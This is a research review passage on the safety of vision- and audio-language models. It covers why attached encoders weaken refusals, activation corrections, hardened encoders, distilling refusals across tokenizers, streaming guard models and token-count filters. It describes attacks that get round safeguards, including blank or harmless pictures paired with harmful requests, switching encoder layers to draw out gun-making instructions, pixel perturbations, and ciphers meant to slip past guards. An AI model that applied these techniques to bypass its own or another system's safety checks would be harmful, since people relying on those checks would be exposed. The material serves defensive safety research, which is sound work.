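Much of the research uses LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model that joins an image encoder called CLIP to the chat model Vicuna. A picture passes through the 7-billion-parameter version in three steps:

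1. CLIP cuts the picture into square patches 14 pixels wide and turns each patch into a vector. A picture of 336 by 336 pixels gives 24 × 24 = 576 patches.
2. CLIP's 24 layers pass information between the patches. LLaVA takes the vectors that come out of the second-to-last layer.
3. The projector converts these vectors for Vicuna, whose 32 layers process them together with the typed words.

If $E^{(l)}(x)$ is the encoder's output at layer $l$ for the picture $x$, $P$ the projector, $e_T$ the embeddings of the text and $\pi$ the language model, the answer is

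$$y = \pi\big(P(E^{(l)}(x)),\, e_T\big).$$

Text input can only give the model vectors from its embedding table, but the projector can map an image patch to any point in the same space. Training rewards the projector for producing vectors that help the model talk about images, whether or not they resemble any word's embedding. Vicuna learned its refusals from text conversations, so that training included no vectors from outside the table.

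### A blank picture is enough

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, tested two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and a related model, ShareGPT4V, all built from CLIP and Vicuna. They used 1,110 harmful requests from VLSafe, each paired with a harmless picture that isn't needed to answer it. They also tested the requests with a blank picture, with a written caption in place of the picture, and alone. A Llama 3.1 model judged the answers. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers, and its last two rows show the effect of a correction they applied while the model was running.

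| Input | LLaVA 7B | LLaVA 13B | ShareGPT4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request with its picture | 61.53 | 31.80 | 57.09 |
| Request with a blank picture | 56.87 | 38.51 | 52.36 |
| Request with a caption | 5.52 | 1.25 | 5.32 |
| Request alone | 1.91 | 0.68 | 4.13 |
| Request with its picture, one shared correction | 5.41 | 4.95 | 1.91 |
| Request with its picture, separate correction for each request | 3.15 | 0.79 | 1.46 |

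Each model's weights are the same in every row of the table, so damage to the weights can't explain the jump from 1.91 to 61.53 percent. The picture's content doesn't explain it either, since a blank picture did about as much harm as a real one, and a caption did very little. The gap was smaller on 330 jailbreak prompts, where LLaVA 7B gave unsafe answers to 21.52 percent with a picture and 12.73 percent without.

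To see how a picture changes the model's activations, Liu and colleagues plotted those at the last position of the top layer along the two directions in which they varied most. Inputs with a picture, blank or not, formed a cluster clearly separate from text-only inputs. The plot alone doesn't show that this shift weakens refusal, because any model that represents whether a picture is present would produce some separation.

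The correction is better evidence. Let $h_o$ be the activation for a request with its picture, $h_t$ the activation for the request alone, and $h_c$ the activation for the request with a meaningless picture. The corrected activation is

$$h^* = h_o + \alpha\,(h_t - h_c).$$

The term in brackets removes the shift that any picture would cause and keeps the effect of this particular picture. Suppose one number in the activation measures how harmful the request looks, and it is 5 for the text alone, 2 with a blank picture and 2.5 with a photograph. With $\alpha = 1$, the corrected value is 2.5 + (5 − 2) = 5.5. (A later equation in the paper has the opposite sign, which would push the activation further from its text-only value.) The shared version estimates one direction per layer from a set of prompts. The separate version computes the difference for each request, so the model has to process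 two more inputs each time.

Both versions brought LLaVA 7B's unsafe rate close to its text-only level without any training, so the model had kept its ability to refuse. As in the retokenization experiments with OLMo-2, the layers that produce refusals seem to work but receive too weak a signal. The correction lowered LLaVA 7B's scores by at most about two points on each of two tests of ordinary ability. Those tests contain everyday picture questions and science questions, so they wouldn't detect over-refusal. The method also needs some tuning, since doubling the correction damaged the answers and correcting only layers 5 to 24 left the unsafe rate at 16.94 percent.

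In VLSafe, the harmful content is in the text of the request, which is the easiest case for a correction that moves activations back toward those of text-only input. If the request were "How do I make this?" next to a picture of a bomb, the text alone would give the model no reason to refuse.

A more direct option, for developers who can train the model, is to fine-tune it on safety examples that include pictures. Fine-tuning LLaVA 7B on one such set, VLGuard, reduced its unsafe rate to 2.03 percent with one recipe and 0.23 percent with another. Developers can instead distill the text model's refusals into the combined model, which requires fewer such examples.

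### Same encoder, different layer

Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues (2025) came close to a controlled replacement of the encoder in *Layer-wise Alignment*. In LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and Llama 3.2 Vision, they changed only $l$, the encoder layer from which the model takes its image vectors, and kept the encoder, projector and language model fixed. The projector accepts vectors from every layer because they are all the same size, but it has learned to convert only those from the default layer.

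LLaVA-NeXT was given a harmless picture of cars and asked for a tutorial on making a gun from household items. It refused when it used vectors from its image encoder's default layer, but began giving instructions when the vectors came from layer 10 or 11.

The table shows LLaVA-1.5's results on combinations of ten harmful requests and ten harmless pictures, averaged over groups of layers. "Repaired" means after the further training described below. Human raters judged a sample of the answers without knowing which version produced them. The last column is the unrepaired model's accuracy on ordinary questions about pictures. All figures are percentages.

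| Encoder layers | Harmful answers, Llama Guard | Same, repaired | Harmful answers, human raters | Same, repaired | Picture questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 75.38 | 45.15 | 29.54 | 17.50 | 24.80 |
| 9 to 16 | 70.00 | 47.50 | 55.10 | 20.00 | 47.25 |
| 17 to 24 | 48.50 | 21.25 | 66.00 | 12.72 | 74.14 |

The guard model and the human raters disagree about which layers are worst. The raters are probably more accurate for the early layers, where the model can barely use the picture and some answers are incoherent. The last row, which uses vectors from layers 17 to 24, matters most in practice because a developer who tested only picture understanding would have noticed little wrong. The model still answered about three quarters of the picture questions correctly, but the raters found that it gave harmful answers to two thirds of the harmful requests.

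Bachu and colleagues conclude from layer-by-layer plots that using a layer other than the default makes harmful answers more likely. The averages in the table don't show how much more likely, because the default layer is already far from safe. Liu and colleagues measured 61.53 percent for the same family of models at the default layer, with different requests and a different judge.

A real replacement could affect safety more than this test did, because a different encoder would produce less familiar vectors than another layer of the same one. But the developer would normally retrain the projector to convert those vectors, which could reduce the effect. Bachu and colleagues deliberately didn't retrain it.

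They repaired this using reinforcement learning with vectors from the new layer. The model answers a harmful request paired with a harmless picture, and a reward model trained on human preferences scores the answer. Training raises the expected score, while a penalty keeps the model close to its earlier behavior. The encoder and projector stay frozen, and only small added matrices in the language model change. On a separate set of harmful requests, the average attack success rate fell from 50.58 to 10.50 percent, and accuracy on picture questions changed by less than one point in every group of layers. The training covers one layer at a time, so a developer who changed the layer again would have to repeat it.

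### Hazards the model sees but doesn't act on

A picture can make a request dangerous even when its text is harmless, as when someone asks "Can I cross now?" and the traffic light is red. In *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026) built 60 pairs of pictures that differ only in one small region, such as the traffic light, so that the request is safe with one picture and unsafe with the other. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-32B, InternVL3-8B and Gemma-3-12B whether each combination was safe. To test perception separately, they also asked about the detail itself ("Is the traffic light red?").

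The three models answered the perception question correctly for both pictures in 48 to 51 of the 60 pairs, but judged safety correctly in only 28, 15 and 23. They called 78 unsafe pictures safe, and had correctly perceived the dangerous detail in 61 of them. So in most of these errors, the encoder had supplied the information but the language model did not use it.

To find where the judgment forms, the researchers copied activations from the safe input into the run with the unsafe one, at one layer and one group of positions at a time. If $P^s$ and $P^u$ are the probabilities of the answer "safe" for the two inputs, and $\tilde{P}^u$ is the probability after copying, the recovery is

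$$R = \frac{\tilde{P}^u - P^u}{P^s - P^u}.$$

A recovery of 1 means that the copied activations carry the whole difference between the two judgments. In early layers, the positions of the changed region carried much of this difference. In middle layers, the text after the picture did. The last position carried nearly all of it from layer 44 of 64 onward in Qwen2.5-VL, layer 18 of 28 in InternVL3 and layer 26 of 48 in Gemma-3.

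The information has to pass through the text after the picture. Blocking attention from the last position to the picture left at least 92 percent of the difference between the judgments. Blocking attention from that text to the picture, in the layers where this had the most effect, left 24 to 56 percent.

Hazards get lost between the picture and the text that follows it. When a model perceived a hazard but missed its significance, the activations in the changed region of the picture looked normal, but those of the text after the picture moved only 9 to 20 percent as far toward "unsafe" as in correctly judged cases. When the question was about perception instead, the text activations moved 75 to 85 percent as far.

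Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues then strengthened the weak step by multiplying the attention weights from the text to selected image positions by 32. They selected the 10 percent of positions that would push the text most toward "unsafe". This recovered 32 of 59 missed hazards, compared with at most 18 for the alternatives they tried, and raised the number of correctly judged pairs from 66 to 93 of 180. On a separate benchmark of 600 pairs, the three models' correct pairs rose from 107 to 137, from 72 to 187 and from 191 to 290.

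The study also used pairs in which the picture stays the same and one word of the request changes. A single direction in the models' activations controlled the safety judgment for both kinds of pair, and the directions estimated from words and from pictures had a cosine similarity of 0.92. In these models, pictures and text therefore share a representation of danger, and a developer may not need a separate safety mechanism for pictures. But the experiments mostly trace the models' yes-or-no answers to questions about safety. When activations were moved toward "unsafe", free-form answers included warnings of a risk more often, but the study doesn't test whether the models would refuse harmful requests.

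### Replacing the encoder with a hardened one

A new encoder can also make a model safer. Attackers can change a picture's pixels so that the model produces toxic text, whether or not the picture also works on other models. A developer can harden an encoder $E$ by training it to give an altered picture nearly the same vectors as the original encoder gives the clean one:

$$\min_{E}\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big\|E(x + \delta) - E_{\text{orig}}(x)\big\|^2.$$

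The inner step searches for the most damaging change $\delta$ that alters no pixel value by more than $\epsilon$, and the outer step trains the encoder to resist it. Because the vectors for clean pictures stay close to the old ones, the projector and language model could in principle stay unchanged.

*Robust-LLaVA* (2025) compares versions of LLaVA under a strong attack that could change each pixel value by up to half its range. LLaVA produced 503 toxic outputs with the original CLIP encoder and 137 with the best hardened encoder. Two hardened versions of CLIP, FARE and Sim-CLIP, also did better than the original. These totals measure the effect of the encoder alone only where the rest of the model was the same. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) reports better resistance than with FARE, but its strongest model also had adversarial training during instruction tuning, so the encoder was not the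 only change.

A hardened encoder gives little protection against harmful requests that come with ordinary pictures. If it reproduces the original encoder's vectors for clean pictures, the language model receives the same input as before, and a blank picture should weaken refusal just as much. Hardening may also make the model worse at handling natural variation. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026), hardened CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP in most tests of classification, segmentation and visual question answering on difficult natural images.

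### The same request in text and speech

Much like an image encoder, an audio encoder turns short stretches of sound into vectors for the language model. Comparisons with text are easier for speech than for images because a researcher can give a model exactly the same words as text and as audio. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this with 520 harmful requests and ten models in *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations*, using synthetic voices that sounded neutral or expressed one of five emotions. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers for seven of the models.

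| Model | Text | Neutral speech | Average over all six voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALMONN 13B | 48.46 | 72.88 | 73.55 |
| Typhoon-audio | 45.19 | 64.04 | 68.21 |
| SALMONN 7B | 23.65 | 34.23 | 28.12 |
| SpeechGPT | 19.04 | 17.50 | 15.06 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.35 | 3.08 | 3.39 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 1.15 | 3.27 | 4.88 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.96 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

Averaged over the six voices, speech raised the rate of unsafe answers compared with text in six of the ten models and lowered it in four. The large increases were all in models that already gave many unsafe answers to text. Models that refused reliably in text mostly did so with speech too, though tone of voice could still affect their answers. MiniCPM-o, for example, gave unsafe answers to 16.92 percent of requests spoken in a very angry voice.

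The size of the gap also depends on the measure. For SALMONN 7B, the share of answers without a refusal phrase rose from 19.81 percent in text to 82.69 percent in neutral speech, but the unsafe rate rose by only about 11 points. Many of its answers to speech evidently neither refused nor helped. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) likewise found only small differences in toxicity between audio and text. Phi4 was more toxic in response to audio, and Qwen2 in response to text.

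Newer models' refusal of plainly harmful requests drops little when the requests are spoken instead of written. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared text and speech in English and Chinese. In English, Gemini 3 Pro (since superseded) refused 82.5 percent of such requests in text and 92.1 percent in clear speech, while Kimi-Audio refused 99.4 and 98.5 percent. On jailbreak prompts, the refusal rate rose from 17.4 percent in text to 47.7 percent in speech for Gemini 3 Flash, but fell from 78.0 to 63.3 percent for Kimi-Audio.

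Other safety behavior carried over to speech less well. When users asked the model to repeat, format or save credentials such as passwords and card numbers, Gemini 3 Pro disclosed them in 23.9 percent of cases in text and 77.7 percent in clear speech. Gemini 3 Flash's rate rose from 68.5 to 89.8 percent. The open models disclosed credentials slightly less often in speech than in text, but still in more than 60 percent of cases. A developer who checked only refusals of harmful requests would have concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was safer in speech.

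Wang and colleagues also tested requests that are harmless as text but risky given the sound, such as a child asking how to use a power drill. Gemini 3 Pro took account of the child's voice in 39.5 percent of such cases and GPT-4o Audio in none, even though the models' instructions mentioned that the voice and background might matter. When the researchers gave three text models the written request with the note "The speaker is a child", the safest model responded appropriately in 92.5 percent of cases. A model can often detect a cue without acting on it, as with the missed hazards in pictures. GPT-4o Audio detected other people talking in the background in 57.5 percent of cases when asked, but took account of them in only 8.3 percent of its answers to sensitive questions.

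### Encoders attached late and models trained on both from the start

Developers increasingly train on pictures and text together instead of attaching an encoder to a finished chat model. This might help because the language model's layers would process image vectors throughout training. *FusionAudit* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) compared 18 open models with different designs. It changed only the picture, not the typed question, and counted how often a previously correct answer became wrong. The table gives average percentages.

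| Design | Correct before the attack | Strongest pixel attack | Wrong answer pasted over the picture | Wrong answer blended into the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder attached late (4 models) | 34.5 | 88.8 | 26.5 | 15.3 |
| Trained jointly, picture enters once (7 models) | 68.4 | 73.7 | 20.9 | 34.5 |
| Picture involved throughout the layers (7 models) | 77.7 | 56.8 | 13.2 | 28.2 |

Models with more closely integrated encoders tend to resist pixel attacks and pasted text better, but not text that looks like a natural part of the picture. Zhang and colleagues call the trend correlational, since the models also differ in family, size and training data. The four models with late-attached encoders were also weaker before any attack, answering only about a third of the questions correctly on average. But the trend holds among similarly sized models in Alibaba's Qwen family, where the share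 of answers that at least one attack could change fell from 79.5 percent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 73.1 percent for Qwen3-VL-8B and 59.5 percent for Qwen3.5-9B.

These rates measure wrong answers rather than harmful ones, and the study does not cover jailbreaks. A model trained on pictures from the start could still refuse less often when given a picture if its safety training used only text.

Integrating the encoder more closely with the language model may also make an attack's effects harder to undo. Zhang and colleagues took answers that a pixel attack had changed and restored the language model's clean activations from the first layer up to a chosen depth. At least one depth recovered the correct answer in 92.2 percent of cases for late-attached encoders, but in only 25.6 percent for the most integrated designs, probably because the altered image keeps feeding into later layers. A defense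 that cleans up activations near the start of the language model could therefore work on a model with a late-attached encoder and fail on its more integrated successor.

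## Can safety training and guard models be reused with a different vocabulary?

Developers build up safety material for a model, including harmful prompts for testing, preference data (pairs of answers with the better one marked), written principles, graded examples, and guard models that screen inputs or outputs. How much of it still works after a change of vocabulary depends mainly on the form they store it in.

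Prompts and model refusals stored as text are easy to reuse with a different vocabulary, because their meaning doesn't change and the new tokenizer can encode them again.

Token numbers can't be reused in this way. For example, number 5,000 might stand for " lock" in the old vocabulary and for a fragment of a Russian word in the new one. A training set saved as the old token numbers would be gibberish under the new vocabulary, although the developer could recover the text with the old tokenizer.

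Some safety training uses next-token probabilities as its target, and these are harder to reuse. Decoding the tokens to text doesn't convert the probabilities to the new vocabulary, so they need the kind of alignment used in cross-tokenizer distillation.

### Reusing safety learned in pretraining

In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used both text and probabilities to transfer safety from one model to others. Their teacher was SafeLM-1.7B, a small model whose developers built safety into its pretraining. The developers started from the web documents used to pretrain an ordinary model, SmolLM2-1.7B, and rewrote the unsafe ones. They turned moderately unsafe documents into safer versions with more context, and highly unsafe ones into refusal dialogues and educational articles.

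Safety learned this way mostly survives later fine-tuning. Shang and colleagues compared SafeLM and SmolLM2 after the same safety post-training, and again after fine-tuning both on the GSM8K mathematics problems. Fine-tuning raised average attack success on four collections of harmful requests from 0.16 to 0.80 percent for SafeLM, and from 2.58 to 14.16 percent for SmolLM2. But SafeLM was less capable, averaging 27.42 percent on four tests of ability, compared with 48.00 percent for SmolLM2.

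The goal was to give ordinary models the teacher's durable refusals without its weak abilities. When the teacher and student share a tokenizer, the training resembles the third stage of Raje and colleagues' attention linearization. The student writes its own answers, and a frozen teacher corrects its probabilities at every position. The prompts here come from the safety-pretraining text, and each answer has up to 256 tokens.

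If $p_l$ and $q_l$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities at position $l$ of the student's answer $\hat{y}$, the loss is

$$\ell_{\text{on}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; \hat{y} \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\sum_l D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_l \,\|\, q_l)\right].$$

Suppose the student gives "Sure" a probability of 0.6 and "Sorry" 0.4, while the teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9. This position adds $0.6 \log(0.6/0.1) + 0.4 \log(0.4/0.9)$, or about 0.75, to the loss. In practice, the comparison covers only the student's 16 most probable tokens at each position.

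Copying the teacher alone could also pass on its weak abilities. The full loss therefore includes ordinary next-token prediction on example conversations, $\ell_{\text{util}}$:

$$\ell = \alpha\,\ell_{\text{on}} + (1 - \alpha)\,\ell_{\text{util}}, \qquad \alpha = 0.7.$$

The table shows average percentages for SmolLM2-1.7B, which has the same tokenizer as the teacher. "Before" and "after" refer to the later fine-tuning on mathematics.

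| Safety training of SmolLM2 | Attack success before | Attack success after | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety post-training | 2.58 | 14.16 | 48.00 |
| Distillation from a teacher with only safety post-training | 1.78 | 15.82 | 48.12 |
| Distillation from SafeLM, on the teacher's answers | 0.31 | 15.47 | 46.51 |
| Distillation from SafeLM, on the student's own answers | 0.16 | 5.16 | 48.20 |

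Fine-tuning raised attack success by 5.00 percentage points in the student whose own answers SafeLM had corrected, compared with 11.58 points after ordinary safety post-training. The teacher's answers and the corrections both mattered. Training on the teacher's answers makes the student safe at first, but it doesn't cover the harmful continuations the student would write itself. Correcting the student's own answers also matters because distillation can make a model much less safe, as it did with the Llama model fine-tuned on another model's reasoning.

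The protection weakened when the later fine-tuning data included harmful examples. With 10 percent harmful data, attack success on a different set of questions was 51.00 percent for the distilled student and 57.40 percent for the model given ordinary post-training. At 20 percent and above, the two did about equally badly. The teacher, SafeLM, had a rate of only 23.20 percent at that point, so the student had inherited only part of its resistance.

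### Students with a different tokenizer

Two students, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3-8B, use a different tokenizer from SafeLM's, so their results are more relevant to a change of vocabulary. The loss above doesn't work for them because it requires a shared vocabulary.

Shang and colleagues tried two ways of comparing the models. The simpler one, Universal Logit Distillation (ULD), pairs the teacher's and student's tokens by position. In their example, a refusal mentions "ammonium", which is one token for the teacher but two ("ammon" and "ium") for the student, so every later pair covers different text.

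ULD also ignores which token each probability belongs to, because it sorts each model's probabilities from largest to smallest and adds up the differences between the sorted lists. If the student gives "Sure" 0.9 and "Sorry" 0.1, and the teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the sorted lists are identical and the loss is zero. The student would then get no training signal to refuse, even though the teacher strongly favors refusal.

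The better method, called GOLD, first merges tokens into groups that cover the same stretch of text, much like the cross-tokenizer distillation used after a transplant. It then compares tokens with the same spelling in both vocabularies directly, and uses the sorted comparison only for the rest:

$$\ell_{\text{GOLD}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_j \left( w_1\, D_{\mathrm{JS}}(\tilde{p}_j^{\,m} \,\|\, \tilde{r}_j^{\,m}) + w_2\, D_{\mathrm{ULD}}(\tilde{p}_j^{\,u} \,\|\, \tilde{r}_j^{\,u}) \right)\right].$$

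Here $\tilde{p}_j$ and $\tilde{r}_j$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities for group $j$, and $m$ and $u$ mark the matched and unmatched tokens. $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric version of the KL divergence. The weight $w_1$ is the share of the teacher's vocabulary that also appears in the student's, and $w_2 = 1 - w_1$. This loss replaces $\ell_{\text{on}}$ in the full loss.

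| Student and safety training | Attack success before | Attack success after | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, ordinary safety post-training | 0.55 | 18.74 | 51.29 |
| Llama 3B, distillation with ULD | 1.05 | 23.58 | 49.12 |
| Llama 3B, distillation with GOLD | 1.70 | 11.57 | 51.10 |
| Llama 8B, ordinary safety post-training | 0.47 | 16.66 | 52.08 |
| Llama 8B, distillation with GOLD | 0.44 | 11.86 | 54.51 |

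The two rows for ordinary post-training are good evidence that safety training text can be reused with a different tokenizer. The Llama models learned to refuse from the same conversation datasets as SmolLM2, encoded with their own tokenizer, and before fine-tuning they gave even fewer harmful answers than SmolLM2.

The teacher's probabilities carried over less completely, and only with careful alignment. ULD left the 3B student less safe than ordinary post-training did. With GOLD, fine-tuning raised the 3B student's attack success by 9.87 points, compared with 18.19 after ordinary post-training, so the increase was 46 percent smaller. For the 8B student, the increases were 11.42 and 16.19 points, or 29 percent smaller with GOLD. In SmolLM2, distillation cut the increase by 57 percent.

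The shortfall can't be attributed entirely to the tokenizer, because the Llama models also differ from the teacher in size, family and data. SmolLM2, the teacher's ordinary counterpart, is the same size and shares much of its pretraining text. The advantage also wasn't uniform, since on JailbreakBench, one of the four collections, the 8B student was at 18 percent with GOLD and 15 percent with ordinary post-training.

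A developer changing tokenizers should be able to use the old model as a teacher to train the new one to refuse. But most old models learned to refuse in post-training, and in the SmolLM2 experiments, a teacher of that kind gave the student no extra protection against later fine-tuning, even when the two shared a tokenizer. This method also requires the old model's output probabilities, so it doesn't work with a model that returns only text.

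### A student that also sees pictures

Shang and colleagues used the same text-only teacher for Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, a vision-language model already fine-tuned for safety on VLGuard, the set of examples with pictures. They froze its image encoder. Before further fine-tuning, attack success was zero with and without distillation. After fine-tuning on science questions, it rose to 33.26 percent without distillation and 8.82 percent with it. Accuracy on the science questions was nearly the same (80.02 and 79.87 percent), and accuracy on reading text in pictures was higher with distillation (74.50 percent, against 64.56).

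These results suggest that what a model learns from text can help it keep refusing when pictures are present. But unlike the model fine-tuned on VLGuard alone, the distilled model also trained on general questions about pictures from LLaVA-1.5's data. That extra training may explain some of the difference.

Shang and colleagues also tested whether distillation could transfer missing knowledge instead of refusal. The teacher's developers had filtered hazardous biology out of its pretraining data, and the researchers used it to make another model, Zephyr-7B, forget such material. Fine-tuning on mathematics then raised Zephyr's score on a hazardous-biology test only from 31.32 to 31.97 percent. After a standard unlearning method, the same fine-tuning raised the score from 28.07 to 36.25 percent. However, distillation reduced general ability more, with an average score of 51.43 percent, compared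 with 56.94 percent for the standard method.

### Guards that read text and guards that read tokens

A guard model has its own tokenizer, so replacing the main model's tokenizer doesn't change the guard, though it may change the connection between the two. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard that Alibaba's Qwen team released in two forms, which illustrate this.

Qwen3Guard-Gen takes a conversation as text, along with a written safety policy, and writes a verdict of safe, controversial or unsafe. It encodes the text with its own tokenizer, so it can screen any model that produces text.

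Qwen3Guard-Stream checks a response while the main model is still writing it. It adds small classifiers to the last layer of a Qwen3 model. These score the user's prompt once, then each token of the response as it arrives. To avoid false alarms, the guard flags a response as unsafe only after classifying two consecutive tokens as unsafe or controversial. Because it takes token IDs as input, Qwen recommends it mainly for models that share Qwen3's tokenizer, whose tokens can go straight into the guard.

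If the main model gets a new vocabulary, its token numbers no longer match the guard's. The developer must then turn each piece of the answer back into text, encode it in Qwen3's vocabulary and feed the guard the new tokens as they come. This is awkward in a stream because the two vocabularies can split a word differently. If the main model writes "un" and then "locking", but the guard's tokenizer would split the word into "unlock" and "ing", the software can't determine the guard's first token until the second piece arrives. It has to wait briefly or give the guard an unusual split.

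A guard can also become too slow when the tokenizer changes. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, measured a different streaming guard with 8 billion parameters at 9.5 milliseconds per decision, barely faster than the Llama-3 8B model it was screening, which took 9.8 milliseconds per token. If a new tokenizer cut the same text into 30 percent more pieces and the guard processed them one at a time, it would need about 12.4 milliseconds to check the text that the main model writes in 9.8.

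A guard that reads complete text avoids these problems, and it tends to be slightly more accurate because it has the whole answer. On English responses, the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard that reads complete text had an average F1 score of 83.9 out of 100, and the streaming version scored 81.1. F1 combines the share of harmful items the guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. But the complete-text version can't stop an answer halfway unless the developer runs it repeatedly on the unfinished text.

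*SentGuard* (2026) introduces a compromise, a guard that checks the answer at the end of each sentence while the main model writes the next one. The user sees only sentences that have passed. A sentence ends in the same place in any vocabulary, so this schedule doesn't have to change with the tokenizer.

A guard model that reads text should also be protected against the retokenization attacks that worked on OLMo-2, because it tokenizes the text itself and gets the ordinary tokens. If it received token IDs from the main model instead, it would get the tokens the attacker chose.

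### Reusing a guard's training labels

A developer who retrains a streaming guard on a new base model, perhaps so that it shares the main model's new tokenizer, needs to know whether the old training labels still fit. For Qwen3Guard-Stream, the Qwen team marked the token at which each harmful answer becomes unsafe. To find it, they had several models continue the answer from every token. They chose the first token at which at least 85 percent of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and a large model also judged the text so far to be unsafe. They then labeled that token and every later one unsafe.

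Kavumba and colleagues argue that such labels aren't directly portable, because "the 40th token" is a different place in another tokenizer's version of the text. Their own guard, StreamGuard, learns to forecast instead. For an unfinished answer $y_{\le t}$ to a prompt $x$, they sample $M$ continuations $\tilde{y}^{(m)}$, have a judge $\mathcal{O}$ score each completed answer from 0 to 1, and take the average:

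$$\hat{v}_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathcal{O}\big(x,\; y_{\le t} \,\|\, \tilde{y}^{(m)}\big).$$

The main setup uses 16 continuations, four from each of two Llama and two Qwen models. If 12 were clearly harmful and four harmless, the target would be 0.75. An opening such as "To build a bomb, first you must" would therefore get a high score before anything harmful has appeared.

They built these labels at positions set mostly by Llama 3's tokenizer. To reuse them with other tokenizers, they decoded the tokens up to each position into text and trained Gemma and Qwen guards on the resulting pairs of text and score. The table compares these guards with a Llama guard that used the labels at their original positions. "Missed" is the share of 813 unsafe responses that the guard never flagged, and "false alarms" is the share of tricky harmless responses that it flagged.

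| Guard | Labels from another tokenizer | F1, prompts | F1, responses | Missed (%) | False alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B | No | 86.4 | 80.2 | 5.5 | 6.3 |
| Gemma 3, 1B | Yes | 85.1 | 81.3 | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| Gemma 3, 0.3B | Yes | 79.9 | 75.3 | 4.8 | 11.6 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | Yes | 85.8 | 80.1 | 3.9 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | Yes | 82.3 | 79.4 | 4.7 | 7.2 |

The two larger guards with transferred labels did about as well as the Llama guard on responses, but all four scored lower on prompts. The smallest did clearly worse on both, with an F1 of 60.1 on ToxicChat prompts (the Llama guard scored 74.9) and nearly twice the false-alarm rate. Kavumba and colleagues attribute the small models' weak results to limited capacity.

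That explanation is plausible, but the comparison can't confirm it because it includes no Gemma or Qwen guard trained on labels built with its own tokenizer. The effect of moving the labels therefore can't be separated from the effects of model family and size. The tokenizer probably didn't cause the lower scores on prompts, since the guard receives the whole prompt and the label doesn't have to be tied to a position in the text.

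Boundary labels also look more portable than the paper suggests. A developer who still has the old tokenizer can convert "the 40th token" into a position in the text and find the new token that covers it. The result would be off by less than a token, which hardly matters when people often disagree about the exact token. Developers should therefore save every label, whatever its kind, with its position in the text.

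Some guards use the main model's internal activations as input instead of text or tokens. Kavumba and colleagues point out that these guards depend on one model's architecture and weights, so changes to either can break them, not just a new vocabulary.

### Lists of safety tokens

Some defenses depend on a list of particular tokens. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, built such a list by comparing a safety-trained model with its base version:

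1. The safety-trained model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answers a set of harmful questions.
2. At every position in these answers, both models assign a probability to each token in the vocabulary.
3. For each token, they subtract the base model's probability from the safety-trained model's and average the difference over all positions and answers.
4. They keep the 50 tokens with the largest averages.

The top ten tokens include "I", "'m", "cannot", "but" and "assistant". In a test of the list, raising the scores of all 50 tokens by a constant at each step while Qwen2.5-7B wrote its answers cut attack success from 33.5 to 0.5 percent. Blocking the tokens raised it to 41.5 percent. The test doesn't measure refusals of harmless requests, and a model pushed toward "I" and "cannot" would probably refuse many of those too.

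Wang and colleagues mainly use the list in fine-tuning, where they penalize a model for moving away from its original probabilities on these tokens. When they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to classify news articles, using data that was one tenth harmful, attack success on HarmBench was 95.0 percent without the penalty and 13.5 percent with it.

They store the list as a row of numbers with one entry for each token in the vocabulary. After a change of tokenizer, the same row would single out 50 unrelated tokens. Their control experiment suggests that the defense would then do nothing, since raising the scores of random tokens left attack success at 35.0 percent, slightly above the 33.5 percent with no intervention. The outdated list would not cause an error message.

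Translating the list by spelling is better, but it doesn't always work. If the new tokenizer splits "cannot" into "can" and "not", raising "can" also makes "I can help" more likely. A byte-level model has no token for the word. Recomputing the list is safer and requires only harmful prompts and two models with the new vocabulary, one from before safety training and one from after.

*Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) describes a related detector that reuses its choice of tokens across models but needs a detection threshold set on each target model. It picks the tokens whose probability differs most between harmful and harmless prompts in a reference model, then maps them, with weights, to the target model's tokenizer. It sets the threshold by running a reference set of prompts through the target model.

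### Filters that count characters per token

Attackers sometimes hide a harmful request in a cipher that the model can read but a guard can't. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) detects such text by dividing the number of characters in a prompt by the number of tokens. Enciphered text splits into many more tokens than ordinary English. In one example, a 613-character passage takes 128 tokens in plain English and 294 after every letter moves three places along the alphabet, so the average falls from 4.8 characters per token to 2.1.

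They tested about 20,000 English prompts, each also encoded in five ways, and looked for the threshold that best separates plain from encoded text for each tokenizer. The best threshold was 2.69 for Qwen 3's tokenizer, 2.71 for Llama 3.2's, 2.81 for Gemma 3's and 2.92 for GPT-4o's. Each tokenizer's own threshold classified at least 99.7 percent of the prompts correctly.

These thresholds are close together, so an old one might work tolerably with a similar tokenizer. But if a new tokenizer produced 30 percent more tokens, as Anthropic's does, a legitimate prompt's average would fall from 3.5 characters per token to 2.7, and a filter set at 2.92 would reject it. With a byte-level model, plain and encoded English would both average about one character per token, so no threshold could separate them.

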